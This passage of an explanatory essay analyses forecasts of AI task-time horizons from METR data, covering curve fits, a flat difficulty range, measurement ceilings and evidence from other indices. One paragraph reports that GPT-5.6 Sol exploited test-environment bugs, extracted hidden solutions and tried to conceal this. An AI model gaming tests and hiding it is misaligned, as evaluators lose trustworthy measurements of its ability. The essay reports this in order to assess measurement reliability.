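| Path of ability | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
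| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| S-shaped | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The straight-line fit has the horizon doubling every 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This agrees with METR's 131 days for the same period. Moss notes that his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, starting with a rough guess about the date and updating it using METR's measurements. The guess hardly changed, so the measurements contain almost no information about whether or when horizons become infinite. The power-law fit did give some evidence that growth is faster than exponential rather than slower.

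People who work on METR's analysis responded to Moss's post. They accepted much of his approach but disputed his claim that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, and Moss withdrew part of his reasoning for that claim. The dispute affects the level of those horizons more than their growth. Moss estimates that it changes forecast dates by about a year at most.

Those forecasts used only models from 2023 onward. When Moss added older models, a bend appeared that no smooth curve followed well. Korenblit, a data science student, fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, the shape expected if growth switched to a faster exponential. The bend fell in early 2024, and the bent line received 64% of the weight against a single straight line. Korenblit described this as a lean, not a clear win. The date also fits poorly with reasoning models as the cause, since the first of them came months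 later, but it is uncertain because so few models determine it.

The data do not rule out a slowdown either. METR rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so a small change in the data can greatly change the predicted ceiling. That similarity is a good reason not to forecast with an S-shaped curve, but it also means past horizons can't exclude one.

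### The easy range between 2 and 30 minutes

A doubling of the horizon may not always require the same improvement. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how hard each task is for AI models and comparing that difficulty with the time humans take. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve, and used the same one for all 26 models.

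The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This could produce a false speed-up if models had crossed the easy range during the period of fast growth, but they crossed it earlier, when growth was slower. By Lee's figures, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 one of about 40 minutes in December 2024. The leading models therefore spent most of 2023 and 2024 on the supposedly easy tasks, and their horizons doubled about every 6.3 months. On the harder tasks beyond that range, the horizon rose from 40 minutes with o1 to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in February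 2026, doubling every 3.4 months.

The easy range also has less effect on METR's published horizons than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian calculated each model's ability without converting it to human time, and the rescaled abilities matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line averages over the flat range, so its horizons behave much like a direct measure of ability. On that scale, each equal gain multiplies a model's odds of completing any given task by the same factor. The recent steepening in METR's series is therefore also a steepening in ability, which the flat range doesn't explain. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with METR's.

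Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth METR found, but they warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than 30 hours, the length of METR's longest. If it rose less steeply there, a modest gain in ability would lengthen horizons sharply, which would look like superexponential growth. This resembles the claim that long tasks need few new skills, except that Nguyen and Fithian consider a steeper rise equally possible.

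### Why METR can't run the test at the top

Estimating a model's 50% horizon reliably requires enough tasks that the model fails about half the time. On 8 May 2026 METR listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long.

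Five tasks are far too few to measure a horizon reliably. Suppose an agent can do exactly half of all tasks of about 16 hours, and it either always or never succeeds at a given task. Its true horizon is 16 hours. Among five such tasks chosen at random, there is a 19% chance that it can do at least four and a 19% chance that it can do at most one. If only those five tasks determined the horizon, and the success curve had a steepness β of 1, a score of four out of five would give a horizon of 64 hours and one out of five would give 4 hours. Running each task more often would not help much, since repeated runs of the same task usually agree.

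Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, created another problem. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done, more often than any public model METR had tested. METR estimates its horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the cheating is treated. The two estimates are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at 4 months per doubling. METR doesn't consider any of its estimates for this model reliable.

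The Mythos Preview result is the last point on METR's chart in Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 analysis. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a published horizon. The series therefore becomes unreadable just where the four explanations begin to differ, since all of them predicted horizons above 25 hours by the end of 2026.

Longer tasks would fix this, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, only five have measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

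The 80% horizon might avoid the ceiling because it is much shorter and falls where METR has many more tasks. It was about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, compared with 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the original study. At that rate it doubled every 5 months, slower than the 3.2 months for the 50% horizon. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different task sets and METR's old penalty made the earlier one too low. METR's alternative curves can also double Opus 4.6's figure. Still, a speed-up that appears mainly in the 50% horizon of models near the ceiling is weaker evidence of faster growth than one that appears at both success rates.

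### Evidence from other measures

Some newer evidence uses other measures of ability that avoid the ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score that doesn't depend on human time. METR used an index of this kind in its 5 November 2026 report on Anthropic, which it published after more than two months of access to the company's internal data.

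According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On the index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research and development, though it was very unsure of that share. It was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause.

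This is the best evidence so far that progress has accelerated beyond the level reached in 2025. But METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't examine the basis for the conclusion.

The evidence also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He had always doubted this, and he thinks the internal models rule it out. Continued acceleration would fit a superexponential trend, whereas a single jump would fit a temporary boost.

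The report gives no time horizons. If each point on the index still corresponded to the same proportional gain in horizon, an index rising twice as fast would mean horizons doubling in half the time. Nobody has checked whether that relationship holds for tasks longer than a day. If the speed-up comes from AI assistance making research faster, it would not support the argument from per-step error, which relies on the 1/e relationship.

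Hilton has some doubts about his own view because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2026 he discussed an account by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, of how long people take to solve the math problems that AI could solve each year. That time rose from about five seconds for grade-school problems to one minute, then ten minutes, and then 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. If it kept growing tenfold a year, Brown expected AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions, perhaps in 2028. He said it happened much sooner.

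Hilton had assumed that an AI's horizon in human time grows in step with the amount of work it can do between pieces of feedback. He would question that assumption if careful measurement confirmed a superexponential trend in mathematics. He said the apparent trend could be misleading because companies announce the problems their systems solve but not the ones they fail to solve, the systems may use far more compute on famous problems, and nobody knows how to time people on problems that almost no one can solve. Epoch's mathematics index had not accelerated over the same period, but Hilton didn't consider that decisive, because the index could rise steadily while horizons in human time accelerated.

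However, evidence from everyday work suggests slower growth. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or extensions of METR's trend would predict. He attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks with automatic scoring leave out.

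Naam's four months of data from one company can't establish a trend. Staff may also give better models harder work of the same length, in which case the measured horizon would understate progress. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that models improved at a similar rate on METR's messier and tidier tasks. But real projects are messier than any of those tasks, so Naam's data could show a slower trend that METR's tasks miss.
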